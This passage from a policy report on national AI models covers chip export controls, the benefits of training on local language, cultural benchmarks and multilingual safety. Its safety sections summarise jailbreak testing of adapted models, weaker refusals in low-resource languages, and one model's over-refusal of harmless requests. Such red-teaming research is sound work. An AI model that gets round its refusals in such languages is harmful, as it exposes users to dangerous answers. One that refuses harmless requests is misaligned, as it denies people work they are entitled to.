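The newest of these controls dates from November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains its purpose. A company that may not import advanced American chips can instead rent time on them in another country's data centre and train a model over the internet. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, wants to close that route. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in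 general.)

The rule reaches three groups, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them:

- More than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea, face new limits on chips for data centres.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are not under embargo, but sellers now need new licences to send them advanced chips. Lutnick judged that they pose a higher than normal risk of passing chips on to others. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.
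- Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must check whether anyone in the embargoed countries owns or controls their customers.

Most of the other countries in this report, including Switzerland, Japan, India, Chile and South Korea, are on neither list, so the rule does not require new licences for chips sold to them. The rule also covers chips and servers, not models, so it does not affect whether a Thai ministry may use ChatGPT.

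The five countries that now need licences include Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which work together on SEA-LION. They can still get chips if a licence is granted, and the American worry about resale to China is real. But governments that wanted their own models partly to avoid depending on the United States now need its permission to get more chips. Those that only post-train someone else's model need fewer chips and are less exposed.

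### How likely another interruption is

The June order shows that the US government can cut off foreign users of a frontier model without warning, including users in allied countries. Before then, this was a prediction. One case is very little evidence of how often it will happen.

The June 2026 order is the first known of its kind in the roughly six and a half years that companies have sold access to large language models over the internet. One order is too few to estimate accurately how often they will happen. If such orders came at random at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in that period would be 0.025 to 5.6, or from about one order every 250 years to almost one a year. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because American policy changed quickly in 2026.

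Several facts suggest that the risk of losing access is higher than before. Lutnick can reimpose the restrictions, OpenAI accepted limits without an order, and President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their strongest models. But the administration also wants the world to buy American AI, and the cut-off damaged that aim, as Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. The administration also backed down in under three weeks. Anthropic has agreed to early testing, so objections could come before a release, when no customer yet depends on the model.

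If that happens, foreign users will more often face delays than sudden cut-offs. They will keep the models they have and get the newest ones weeks or months after American companies do. This would hardly matter to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to people who defend networks against attackers who use the latest tools. A national model that also lags behind the newest ones would not shorten their wait.

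A cut-off covering all of a country's American models and cloud services would be far more harmful, but what happened in June provides almost no evidence about it. The French AI and Digital Council, which favours European models, considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting unlikely. Governments may prepare for one anyway, because distrust can last. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' communications in 2013, recalls that distrust in Europe outlasted the reforms that followed. European judges have since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

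## What does training on local text add?

If a hosted foreign model protects ordinary office work from a cut-off as well as a national model does, training on local text is worth its cost only if it makes a model better at something its users need. In December 2024, Saito and colleagues made the first broad attempt to find out what such training improves. Several of them build Swallow, a family of Japanese-adapted models, and they included Swallow models in the test, so they had some stake in the result.

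Earlier evidence was limited. Saito and colleagues reviewed 15 reports on models for languages including Basque, Thai, Hindi and Turkish, and found that the average report used only 2.5 tests. The reports' findings also conflicted, for example on whether training on local text improves a model's arithmetic.

### A general ability and a Japanese ability

Saito and colleagues tested 35 models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers), ten in Japanese and nine in English. Eleven of the models were trained mainly on English text, four were multilingual, five were Japanese models trained from scratch, and fifteen were English-based models that Japanese developers had trained further on Japanese text. All were base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained, because post-training would have obscured the effect of the training text.

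They began by calculating how closely the scores on each pair of tests moved together. A correlation of 1 means that one score rises in step with the other, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such link. Between the English and Japanese versions of the same kind of test, the correlation was 0.91 for school subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for writing computer code. A model that was good at arithmetic in English was almost always good at it in Japanese. (It need not have been *equally* good. If every model lost 20 points in Japanese, the correlation would be the same.)

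Two tests of knowledge about Japan and a test of translation from English into Japanese did not fit this pattern, as their scores correlated only weakly with scores on the other tests. On one of the knowledge tests, NIILC, models with higher English scores tended to do slightly worse.

Nineteen scores per model are hard to take in, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping scores with a few combined ones. They put all the tests on the same scale and computed the weighted sum of scores on which the 35 models differed most. They then computed another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captured as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. For example, if pupils' marks in algebra, geometry and physics rise and fall together but their music marks are unrelated, the analysis would give one combined mark for the first three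 subjects and another for music.

One combined score accounted for 65% of the differences between the models. Most tests contributed about equally to it, so Saito and colleagues interpreted it as general ability. A second score, which they interpreted as Japanese ability, accounted for 15% and came mostly from the two knowledge tests and translation into Japanese. Models at opposite ends of this second score were about 40 points apart on NIILC. A further 7% reflected arithmetic and programming in both languages.

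Among models trained from scratch, translation from Japanese into English depended about equally on general ability and ability in Japanese. This fits the older observation that models understand a language more easily than they write it.

### The language-specific computing budget

To find out where Japanese ability comes from, the researchers needed a measure of how much Japanese each model had learned from. They started from the usual formula for computing work, C ≈ 6ND, and split the training tokens by language. The language-specific computing budget is

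N × Dₗ

where N is the number of parameters and Dₗ the number of training tokens in language *l*. A model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion Japanese tokens has a Japanese budget of 8×10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 8×10²⁰. Multiplying by 6 gives about 4.8×10²¹ arithmetic operations spent on Japanese.

Saito and colleagues estimate that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 billion Japanese tokens. The Swallow team trained its version on another 100 billion, which raised the Japanese budget from 1.2×10²⁰ to 9.2×10²⁰, almost eightfold, and left the English budget unchanged.

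Across the 25 models with available figures, Japanese ability rose with the logarithm of the Japanese training budget (correlation 0.78) but had little correlation with the English budget (0.16). General ability was strongly correlated with the English budget (0.92). Based on the squared correlations, the Japanese budget is associated with about 61% of the variation in Japanese ability, and the English budget with about 3%. Each doubling of the Japanese budget brings roughly the same gain, so later gains require much larger increases in the budget than early ones.

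The measure counts parameters as much as text, which is awkward for builders. Llama 3 70B was trained on the same 15 billion Japanese tokens as the smaller Llama 3 model, but its Japanese budget is 1.05×10²¹, slightly more than that of the Swallow 8B model. If the budget really drives the ability, a foreign company with no interest in Japan can improve its model's knowledge of the country by training a bigger model on the same mixture of text.

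### How far to trust the inference

Saito and colleagues compared existing models and did not randomly vary how much Japanese text each was trained on, so other differences between the development teams could explain part of the result. For example, the two knowledge tests draw on Japanese Wikipedia, which most Japanese developers probably train on, so "Japanese ability" could partly be memory of that website. Some token counts are also guesses, such as the assumption that 0.1% of Llama's training text was Japanese. The researchers repeated the analysis without the adapted models and again got a correlation of 0.78, but with only ten models.

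They argue less convincingly that developers don't need Japanese text to improve a model's common sense, reading or school knowledge in Japanese. But most of the earlier reports they reviewed found that local text improved common sense (eight of nine) and school subjects (five of seven). In their own results, the smaller Japanese-adapted models tended to beat English models on nearly all the Japanese tests except arithmetic and code. A modest gain from Japanese text is probably hard to see in the overall pattern because the 35 models differ so much in size and general ability. Comparisons of the same model before and after adaptation are more useful to a government choosing between a foreign model and an adapted version of it.

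Japanese is also a well-resourced language, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The study leaves out safety and gives conflicting reasons for doing so. In describing their tests, Saito and colleagues say that developers should deal with safety and bias in post-training. Their ethics statement says that pre-training data is thought to largely shape how harmless and honest a model is, and that local models may unavoidably reinforce a society's own prejudices. If so, the base models were worth testing for safety. The study therefore tests only what local text teaches a model, and leaves out two of the three motives they name for building local models, security and responsible AI for the community.

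### Newer tests of knowledge about Japan

Oka, Shibata and Yoshida (2025) remove the worry about Wikipedia in *JamC-QA*. They had 11 people write four-option questions about Japan and forbade them to take questions from sources like Wikipedia. One question asks which certificate a convenience store cannot print, and another asks what putting away the pine decorations after New Year is called. The table gives the share of 1,045 questions that each of six large models answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

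| Model | Training | All questions | Customs | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Multilingual | 42.8% | 34.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Multilingual | 55.5% | 46.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multilingual | 54.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Llama, adapted to Japanese | 61.1% | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| llm-jp-3 172B (beta) | Japanese, from scratch | 49.1% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Sarashina2 70B | Japanese, from scratch | 68.1% | 73.8% | 65.9% |

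Extra training on Japanese text raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 18 points, putting it ahead of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which is almost six times its size. Size helped too, since the larger Llama beat the original 70B model by 13 points. But training on local text does not guarantee local knowledge. The llm-jp model, which has 172 billion parameters and was trained largely on Japanese text, did worse than Alibaba's Qwen.

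Oka and colleagues work for the company that makes Sarashina, which scored highest. They removed questions that at least four of eight weak models, five of them foreign, could answer. This puts foreign models at a slight disadvantage, but the filter did not change the ranking of the large models. Oka, Shibata and Yoshida (2026) have since enlarged the test to 2,309 questions and again found Japanese models ahead, especially on proverbs, traditional events and local customs.

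The Swallow team has published the before-and-after comparisons that Saito and colleagues' method could not provide. Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes how the team continued the pre-training of two open-weight OpenAI models on 400 billion tokens, nearly half of them Japanese web text. On JamC-QA, the 20-billion-parameter model gained 13.0 points and the 120-billion one gained 11.4. A similar experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gave a gain of 4.6 points over Alibaba's own finished version (Swallow Project, 2026). The training for the OpenAI models also included English, mathematics, code and reinforcement learning, so the Japanese text may not account for all of their gains. The larger model also lost 8.6 points on a hard English science test, and the team does not yet know why.

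### Why facts stay in one language

A model's skill at arithmetic carries over between languages, but its knowledge of Japan apparently does not. An experiment in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev et al., September 2026) offers a reason. The researchers invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and added texts about them to the training data of new bilingual models. Because the facts were fictional, the researchers knew how many times each one had appeared in each language of a model's training data: 0, 20, 100 or 1,000.

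They then fitted a line to the results,

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

and divided β_B by β_A. A ratio of 100% would mean that reading a fact in language B helps the model answer in language A as much as reading it in A would. For a small English–Arabic model the ratio, averaged over both directions, was 0.9%. A model would need to meet a fact about 110 times in one language to gain as much as from a single meeting in the other. English and Russian gave 1.9%, and a model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%.

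To remove the differences in grammar, script and much else between English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that the second used its own set of tokens. The ratio was still about zero, but it rose to 83% when they forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of the numbers that represent them inside the model. At least in these models, the barrier is that the two languages have no tokens in common. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary before training raised the ratio fourteenfold, but only to 12.6% at most.

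These models are small by current standards, and the ratio rose with size, so the largest models probably carry over more facts between languages. The result still supports Saito and colleagues' reading of their data. If facts transfer this poorly, a model asked about Japan in Japanese will answer mostly from the Japanese text it was trained on, however much English text it was also trained on. The bilingual models did get slightly better at predicting text in general, so training on one language does help with another in some way other than facts.

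How much training on text in one language helps a model with another depends on the pair of languages. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) lists shared words, script and tokenization among the factors. *ATLAS* (2025) measured the effect for all 1,444 pairings of 38 languages, using 774 training runs.

### Other languages, and languages with little text

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages, from French and Chinese to Telugu and Nepali. They wanted to know whether a model answers questions about a country better in English or in the local language. A raw comparison mixes two things, because a model may know a local fact best in Telugu and yet read Telugu badly. So they also asked general questions, which need no local knowledge, in both languages. They put all scores on one scale that allows for the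 difficulty of each question, and subtracted:

knowledge gap = (local − English, on local questions) − (local − English, on general questions)

For Telugu and Nepali, models scored 1.22 lower on general questions in the local language than in English, but only 0.27 lower on local questions. The knowledge gap is the difference between these figures, 0.95 in favour of the local language. For example, a model that gets 75% of both kinds of question right in English would get about 47% of general questions and 70% of local questions right in Telugu.

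The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. It was larger for models from the region, such as Chinese models asked about China, though there were few of these. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many models contain more knowledge about a place than their answers reflect, because they handle its language poorly. If so, a developer could get a good part of the benefit by improving the model's command of the language, without adding many new facts. All five adapted models that Zhang and colleagues tested got better at the language relative to English, but the knowledge gap grew for the Greek and Polish models and shrank slightly for the Persian and Arabic ones. This suggests that some adaptation mainly improves fluency.

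The knowledge gap compares a model with itself, so it doesn't measure the model's total knowledge. Native speakers checked the translations, but some of the gap may still come from translation, since a translated question about a festival can lose the word a Telugu text would use for it. The researchers also dropped any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, which removed the models that would have done worst in Telugu and Nepali.

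Those two languages have millions of speakers each, so the results are a poor guide to Māori or Romansh. Saito and colleagues' line does not cover small amounts of text either. By their estimate, every model on it was trained on at least about 2 billion tokens of Japanese, and many communities will never have that much text. If the line did continue downwards, small collections would be more valuable than they look, because going from 10 million tokens to 80 million would improve a model as much as going from 10 billion to 80 billion. That would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

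### Have frontier models caught up?

Leading general-purpose models already do well on most exam-like tests in Japanese. According to the Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2*, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to full marks on six Japanese tests in August 2025, including one on knowledge about Japan. The best models also solved mathematics and science problems about equally well in Japanese and English. In *JBE-QA* (2025), a set of 3,464 true-or-false items from the Japanese bar exam, commercial models with reasoning switched on beat the Japanese-specialised ones. Todo and Ishikawa collected 8,979 questions from eight Japanese professional exams, including those for patent attorneys and accountants, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed most of the exams. GMT8 Press (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 96.9 out of 100 over 15 subjects when the newspaper Nikkei tested it on the January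 2026 university entrance exam.

Law and school history are the best-documented parts of a national culture, though, and textbooks cover them repeatedly, so the case for a remaining gap rests on customs, dialects and local administration. When the Swallow Project revised its leaderboard in May 2026, it dropped a Japanese mathematics test because scores had reached the ceiling but kept JamC-QA, which suggests that models could still improve on it. *x1* (2026) describes models that choose which language to reason in. Their makers added no new knowledge, so any gain came from the choice of language, and the advantage of reasoning in a culture's own language persisted as models grew.

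By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most local questions better in the local language than in English, which means that their developers have already collected a good deal of local text and that the models can use it. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further. A Japanese ministry can no longer justify a national model by saying that foreign ones don't know Japanese law.

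An adapted model may still be justified for a ministry that wants to host its own. The ministry has to compare the adapted model with open-weight models of a size it can run, and at that size the Swallow results show a gain of 5 to 13 points on knowledge about Japan. It makes little difference to the ministry that a closed frontier model knows more.

### Looking facts up instead

A government could also leave the model unchanged and rely on retrieval from a local document store. Saito and colleagues did not test this, but one of their benchmarks is similar. The model gets a passage from Japanese Wikipedia and answers a question about it. Scores on this test followed general ability, whereas scores on NIILC, where the model has to answer from memory, followed Japanese ability. With a different statistical method, the reading test and a common-sense test formed a separate group, which rose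 much more with the English budget (0.79) than with the Japanese one (0.24). So a strong foreign model can probably read a Japanese document well enough to answer from it. Real retrieval is harder than this benchmark because the right passage has to be found first.

The remaining benefit of local training depends on how often the search finds a usable passage. If a foreign model and an adapted one read such a passage equally well, they differ only on the questions where the search fails, so the adapted model's advantage shrinks in proportion to the share of those questions. The 18-point gap between Llama 3.1 70B and its Swallow version would shrink to 1.8 points if the search succeeded for 90% of questions, and to 12.6 points if it succeeded for 30%. A benefits office, whose rules are all in its own files, is close to the first case. An assistant that chats with elderly villagers about their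 festivals is closer to the second, and it may not search when it should.

Retrieval needs much less text than training. Models in Gaber and colleagues' experiment learned a fact gradually, from many differently worded texts, while a search needs only one good document. This helps languages with few documents. Retrieval also suits a community that wants to keep control of its data, because a guardian can remove a recording's transcript from a document store but can't easily remove it from a model's weights.

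Retrieved passages supply facts but do not teach a model to write. Models' ability to translate into Japanese depended on Japanese training text about as strongly as their knowledge of Japan did, so a foreign model with an excellent document store may still give correct answers in clumsy Japanese. Models do so much worse on general questions in Telugu or Nepali that they will presumably misread some of the passages too. A Nepali tax office with a document store would still need a model trained on a good deal of Nepali, whether by a foreign or a local developer.

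## Do local models understand local culture and keep users safe?

The Swallow models show that training on enough local text improves a model's knowledge of a country. Supporters of national models often make the stronger assumption that a model made at home will understand the country better than a foreign one. Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University tested this assumption on ten models from 2024, and also tested whether the models refuse harmful requests.

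Four of the ten models were large: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the French Mistral-123B, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Naver's HyperCLOVA X. The other six had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Two of these were adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 8B: Typhoon, by the Thai company SCBX, and a Nordic model by the research centre AI Sweden.

### Exam questions about six countries

The researchers collected 787 multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly from tests for new citizens, school exams and civil service exams. Each model answered them five times. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers and leaves out English, where every model scored at least 83%.

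| Model | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-123B (France) | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (US) | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Ministral 8B (France) | 86.7 | 55.0 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
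| Qwen2-7B (China) | 89.5 | 85.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | 69.5 | 53.2 | 44.8 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon 8B (Thailand) | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic model 8B (Sweden) | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o led in every language tested except Chinese. On Korean questions it beat HyperCLOVA X by 16 points. Qwen2-72B led on Chinese with 85.3%, but those questions came from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba also uses to evaluate its Qwen models. The Qwen model with a tenth as many parameters got the same score, so the result may partly reflect training on similar exam questions.

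GPT-4o was a much stronger model overall, so, as with the Swallow models, it is fairer to compare each adapted model with its own starting model. On the 227 Thai questions, Typhoon scored 45.8% and Llama 3 8B scored 47.1%. On the 101 Norwegian questions, the Nordic model scored 61.4% and Llama scored 62.4%. These gaps amount to three questions and one question, so adaptation made no measurable difference. The Thai questions came from an exam set that Typhoon's own developer had published, so they were unlikely to be biased against it. Leaving out the questions on subjects like maths and science did not help Typhoon either.

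The Swallow models, by contrast, gained about 5 to 18 points on questions about Japan. The amount of local text may explain the difference, but the makers of most models in the Korean study do not disclose their training data. Exam questions about history and civics may also depend more on general ability than questions about customs do.

Other results in the table favour local training. Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, whose makers had not trained them on Korean, got 37.9% and 33.8% of the Korean questions right, where random guessing would give 25%. Exaone, from the Korean company LG, had the best Korean score of the six small models, although its average across all six languages was 12 points below that of Qwen2-7B. HyperCLOVA X beat Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B by at least 14 points in Korean but scored lower than both on average. This fits Saito and colleagues' finding that general ability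 and knowledge of one country are largely separate. A national model can answer questions about its home country better than foreign models of similar general ability, but still do worse than a much stronger foreign model.

Chae and colleagues also tested whether all ten models scored higher in their home languages. The models averaged 77.3% in their home language and 65.0% in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). The comparison does not adjust for differences in question difficulty between languages. The English questions were the easiest, and English was the home language of both American models, which inflates the apparent advantage.

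### Ratings by native speakers

Exams do not test whether a model gives sensible advice about everyday life, so fifteen native speakers, two or three from each country, rated the models' answers to questions such as how to greet people at a French party or which flowers suit the opening of a Chinese shop. They also rated the models' continuations of passages from well-known novels. They scored each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

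On cultural fit, GPT-4o scored 5.0 on the Norwegian questions, Llama 3 8B scored 2.9 and the Nordic model scored 1.8. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 4.0, Llama scored 3.5 and Typhoon scored 3.0. HyperCLOVA X did better than the other two local models. It scored below GPT-4o on the Korean questions (4.3 against 4.8) but above it on the Korean story (4.7 against 4.3).

Typhoon's clearest gain was in fluency, which Thai raters scored at 3.0 for its answers and 1.0 for Llama's. Adaptation therefore seems to have taught the model to write Thai without adding much knowledge of Thailand. The Nordic model did not improve even in fluency, scoring 1.3 in Norwegian, half of Llama's score.

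The raters' comments show that local models can be wrong about their own culture. Exaone advised guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress, when most wear ordinary formal or casual clothes, and HyperCLOVA X made a similar mistake. Foreign models confused neighbouring countries. Typhoon, for example, answered some Norwegian prompts in Swedish and attributed a Chinese belief about lucky colours to Koreans.

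These ratings are the weakest part of the study. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they always agree. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for the questions and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the stories. Thailand and Norway had only two raters each, so a gap of half a point could come from one person's taste. The Nordic model probably does trail GPT-4o, since that gap is more than three points.

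### Newer Korean models

South Korean models have improved quickly since then. Chae and colleagues added results for two models from late 2024. LG's Exaone 3.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.2% on the Korean questions, ahead of HyperCLOVA X and slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has more than twice as many parameters.

Upstage, a Korean company, released the national model Solar Open 2 in July 2026. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), it scored 90.7% on CLIcK, the public test from which Chae and colleagues took their Korean questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 89.6% and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.2%. These results show that a national model can now match foreign models of a similar class, and that those foreign models also know Korea well. They do not show that Solar Open 2 knows Korea best, because Upstage ran the tests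 itself and left out OpenAI's strongest models.

Upstage also reports that in a blind comparison of 835 turns of Korean conversation, Solar Open 2's answer won 44.1% of the time, DeepSeek's won 26.6%, and the rest were ties. The margins were widest for honesty, safety and the handling of contested Korean issues. Upstage explains that a model can write fluent Korean and still answer from a foreign point of view, though people will disagree about which point of view is right.

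### How adaptation can weaken safety

Chae and colleagues tested how well the refusals that models learn in post-training held up. They gave each model ten requests on subjects such as crime and self-harm, each in 75 versions meant to get past a refusal. Of these 750 attempts, 15.6% succeeded with Llama 3 8B, 34.0% with Typhoon and 70.8% with the Nordic model. The researchers describe the last two rates as two to three times that of the starting model, Llama, but they are 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. When the researchers made the requests plainly, the Nordic model answered five of the ten, Typhoon one and Llama none.

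Further training can have this effect even when the new text is harmless. During adaptation, the developers adjust the weights *w* to reduce the model's prediction error on local text, L_local(*w*). The same weights also produce the refusals, and this goal does not penalise a change that weakens them. Developers can add a penalty by mixing examples of good refusals into the training data, so that the goal becomes

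L_local(*w*) + λ × L_safety(*w*)

where L_safety is the error on those examples and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is zero, the refusals survive only by luck.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the result as forgetting. In its experiments, training Llama 2 and Mistral models on harmless data, including maths problems and computer code, made them answer harmful requests more often. The Nordic model seems to have lost other abilities too, since its Thai score was less than half of Llama's. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) goes further and treats the loss of safety as a structural property of additional training.

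Refusals may be especially easy to lose because safety training is shallow. *SafeAnchor* (2026) summarises research showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, and that models tend to drift back towards how they behaved before post-training. A small shift in the probabilities of those first tokens can turn a refusal into an answer.

Some local models are adapted from Meta's base version of Llama, which has no safety training, so their developers have to supply all of it. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or the Nordic model. Models that haven't been adapted can also be unsafe. Attacks on Mistral's own Ministral 8B succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, the highest rate in the test. How much work a developer puts into safety probably matters more than whether the model is local.

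The test is a limited guide to today's local models. It used only one method of getting past refusals, its adapted models were small and date from 2024, and it did not include GPT-4o or HyperCLOVA X. The published example requests are in English. If the rest were too, the test measured how much English-language safety the adapted models had lost, but a Thai ministry would care more about whether Typhoon refuses harmful requests in Thai.

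*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful requests in Thai. Developers had tuned twelve of the models for Thai or for Southeast Asian languages. Some adapted models were safer than the models they were built from and others were less safe, which the researchers attribute to how carefully developers chose the training data. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were generally the safest, but SeaLLMs-v3, an open model for Southeast Asia with only 7 billion parameters, was nearly as safe.

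Several of these researchers work for the SCBX group, which makes Typhoon. About 19% of the requests came from a dataset that the group used for Typhoon 2's safety training, which may make that model look safer than it is. Even so, the results weaken any claim that adaptation always makes a model less safe.

All kinds of models did worse on requests tied to Thai life than on general ones. The Thai requests used local slang, false rumours that had actually circulated, and breaches of Thai etiquette, and a developer who works only in English would not think to train against them. Some categories, such as disrespect for the monarchy, also reflect Thai rules about speech that people elsewhere would dispute.

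### Foreign models outside English

The main evidence that foreign models are less safe in languages other than English dates from 2023 and 2024. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a 2023 finding that GPT-4, a widely used model, complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English but 79% in low-resource languages. A 2024 study found that people writing in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get harmful content, even when they weren't trying to. Someone asking for medical advice in Swahili could get a dangerous answer that they would not get in English.

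Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), who work at Cohere, a seller of multilingual models, trace the gap to a shortage of safety data and tests outside English in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) supports them with an audit of 20 datasets, where gaps mostly worsened from French to Swahili to Hausa. It also warns that when a company reports testing a model in many languages, readers wrongly assume each test was as thorough as the English one.

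The gap has since narrowed in some developers' models but persisted in others. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the earlier tests with 13 newer models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% in English and three other well-resourced languages. The difference was not statistically significant. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the two rates were within one percentage point of each other. But in the low-resource languages, the rate of unsafe answers was 17.4 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.4 points higher for LG's similarly sized Exaone 3.5. Both are small open-weight models, the kind that a government or university with little money would adapt.

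*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found similar differences between developers. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in both. Aya 101 looked much safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because it understood too little Yoruba to give a useful answer. A safety score therefore means little unless testers also check whether the model understood the question.

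Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes of unsafe answers. Their equation, simplified slightly, gives the chance that a model refuses a harmful request in a given language:

P(safe) = σ((θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is the added difficulty of this particular request in that language. If the terms combine to give 2, the model refuses 88% of the time. If τ is 1 higher for the Swahili version of the request, the total falls to 1 and the model refuses 73% of the time.

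τ was largest for low-resource languages and for requests about physical harm, in categories such as theft and weapons. Poor translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation. An average score for a language can therefore hide subjects that a model handles badly.

In the same study, 22 of the 61 model configurations were least safe in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek, so the pattern is concentrated in a few model families. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

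A ministry choosing a model to host needs to know how safe open-weight models are in its language. Lee and colleagues tested this for Korean with 1,235 requests on subjects such as terrorism and fraud. When the requests were short and plain, the five closed models were on average 4.5 points safer in Korean than in English, but the five foreign open-weight models were 6.0 points less safe. Of the four Korean models, HyperCLOVA X was 15.0 points safer in Korean, and Kanana 2, from the internet company Kakao, was 7.1 points safer. K-EXAONE and the first Solar Open were about equally safe in both languages.

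Anthropic's Claude models gave the least harmful answers to requests worded to get past refusals, and three of the four Korean models were worse than the median. The fourth, Solar Open, did well on this measure but refused about 19% of harmless requests that used similar words, more than any other model. Such a model could refuse to tell a pharmacist which medicines are dangerous together. On this evidence, a model isn't safe just because it is local or foreign.

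### Safety training in the local language

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in a particular language because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but still does not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports the second explanation. The internal calculations of the models it examined already distinguished harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages, and a light correction that left the weights unchanged made the models refuse more often. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also found only a weak connection between prompts in these languages and what the models had learned about safety in English. If this holds for other models, developers may need to strengthen an existing but weak connection, which should take much less data than teaching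 safety from the beginning.

Developers can also preserve a model's existing refusals when they adapt it. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) proposes finding the training examples that would damage safety and removing them before adaptation starts. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a small add-on module that restores refusals after further training. The module is designed for reuse, which would suit teams like AI Singapore's that release a new version every few months.

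Another option is a separate filter that checks requests and answers and works with any model. Newer filters cover up to 119 languages, but their makers rely heavily on examples machine-translated from English, and independent tests still find weaknesses. One test of hate speech in Southeast Asian languages found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog. Translated examples also miss local slang and rumours, the areas where models did worst in Thailand.

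Most evidence that local developers' safety training works still comes from the developers themselves. The South Korean telecoms company KT tested its model against its own list of risks, and *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the model gave more safe answers than the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak baseline, since it had the widest language gap in Lee and colleagues' test. KT also checked whether its model refused too often, as every such test should.

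Independent testing takes a modest amount of skilled work. Lee and colleagues' native speakers typically needed 10 to 25 minutes to translate one harmful request, its harmless counterpart and the scoring questions, and 30 to 60 minutes when they also had to replace American details with Korean ones. At that rate, translating the 565 requests without local details and the 670 with them would take one person roughly 430 to 900 hours, or three to five months. Writing the requests and scoring the answers would take more time, especially in languages where automatic scoring is unreliable. A government could then use the same test on every model it considers, and repeat it whenever a developer releases a new version.

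## Whose values does a national model carry?

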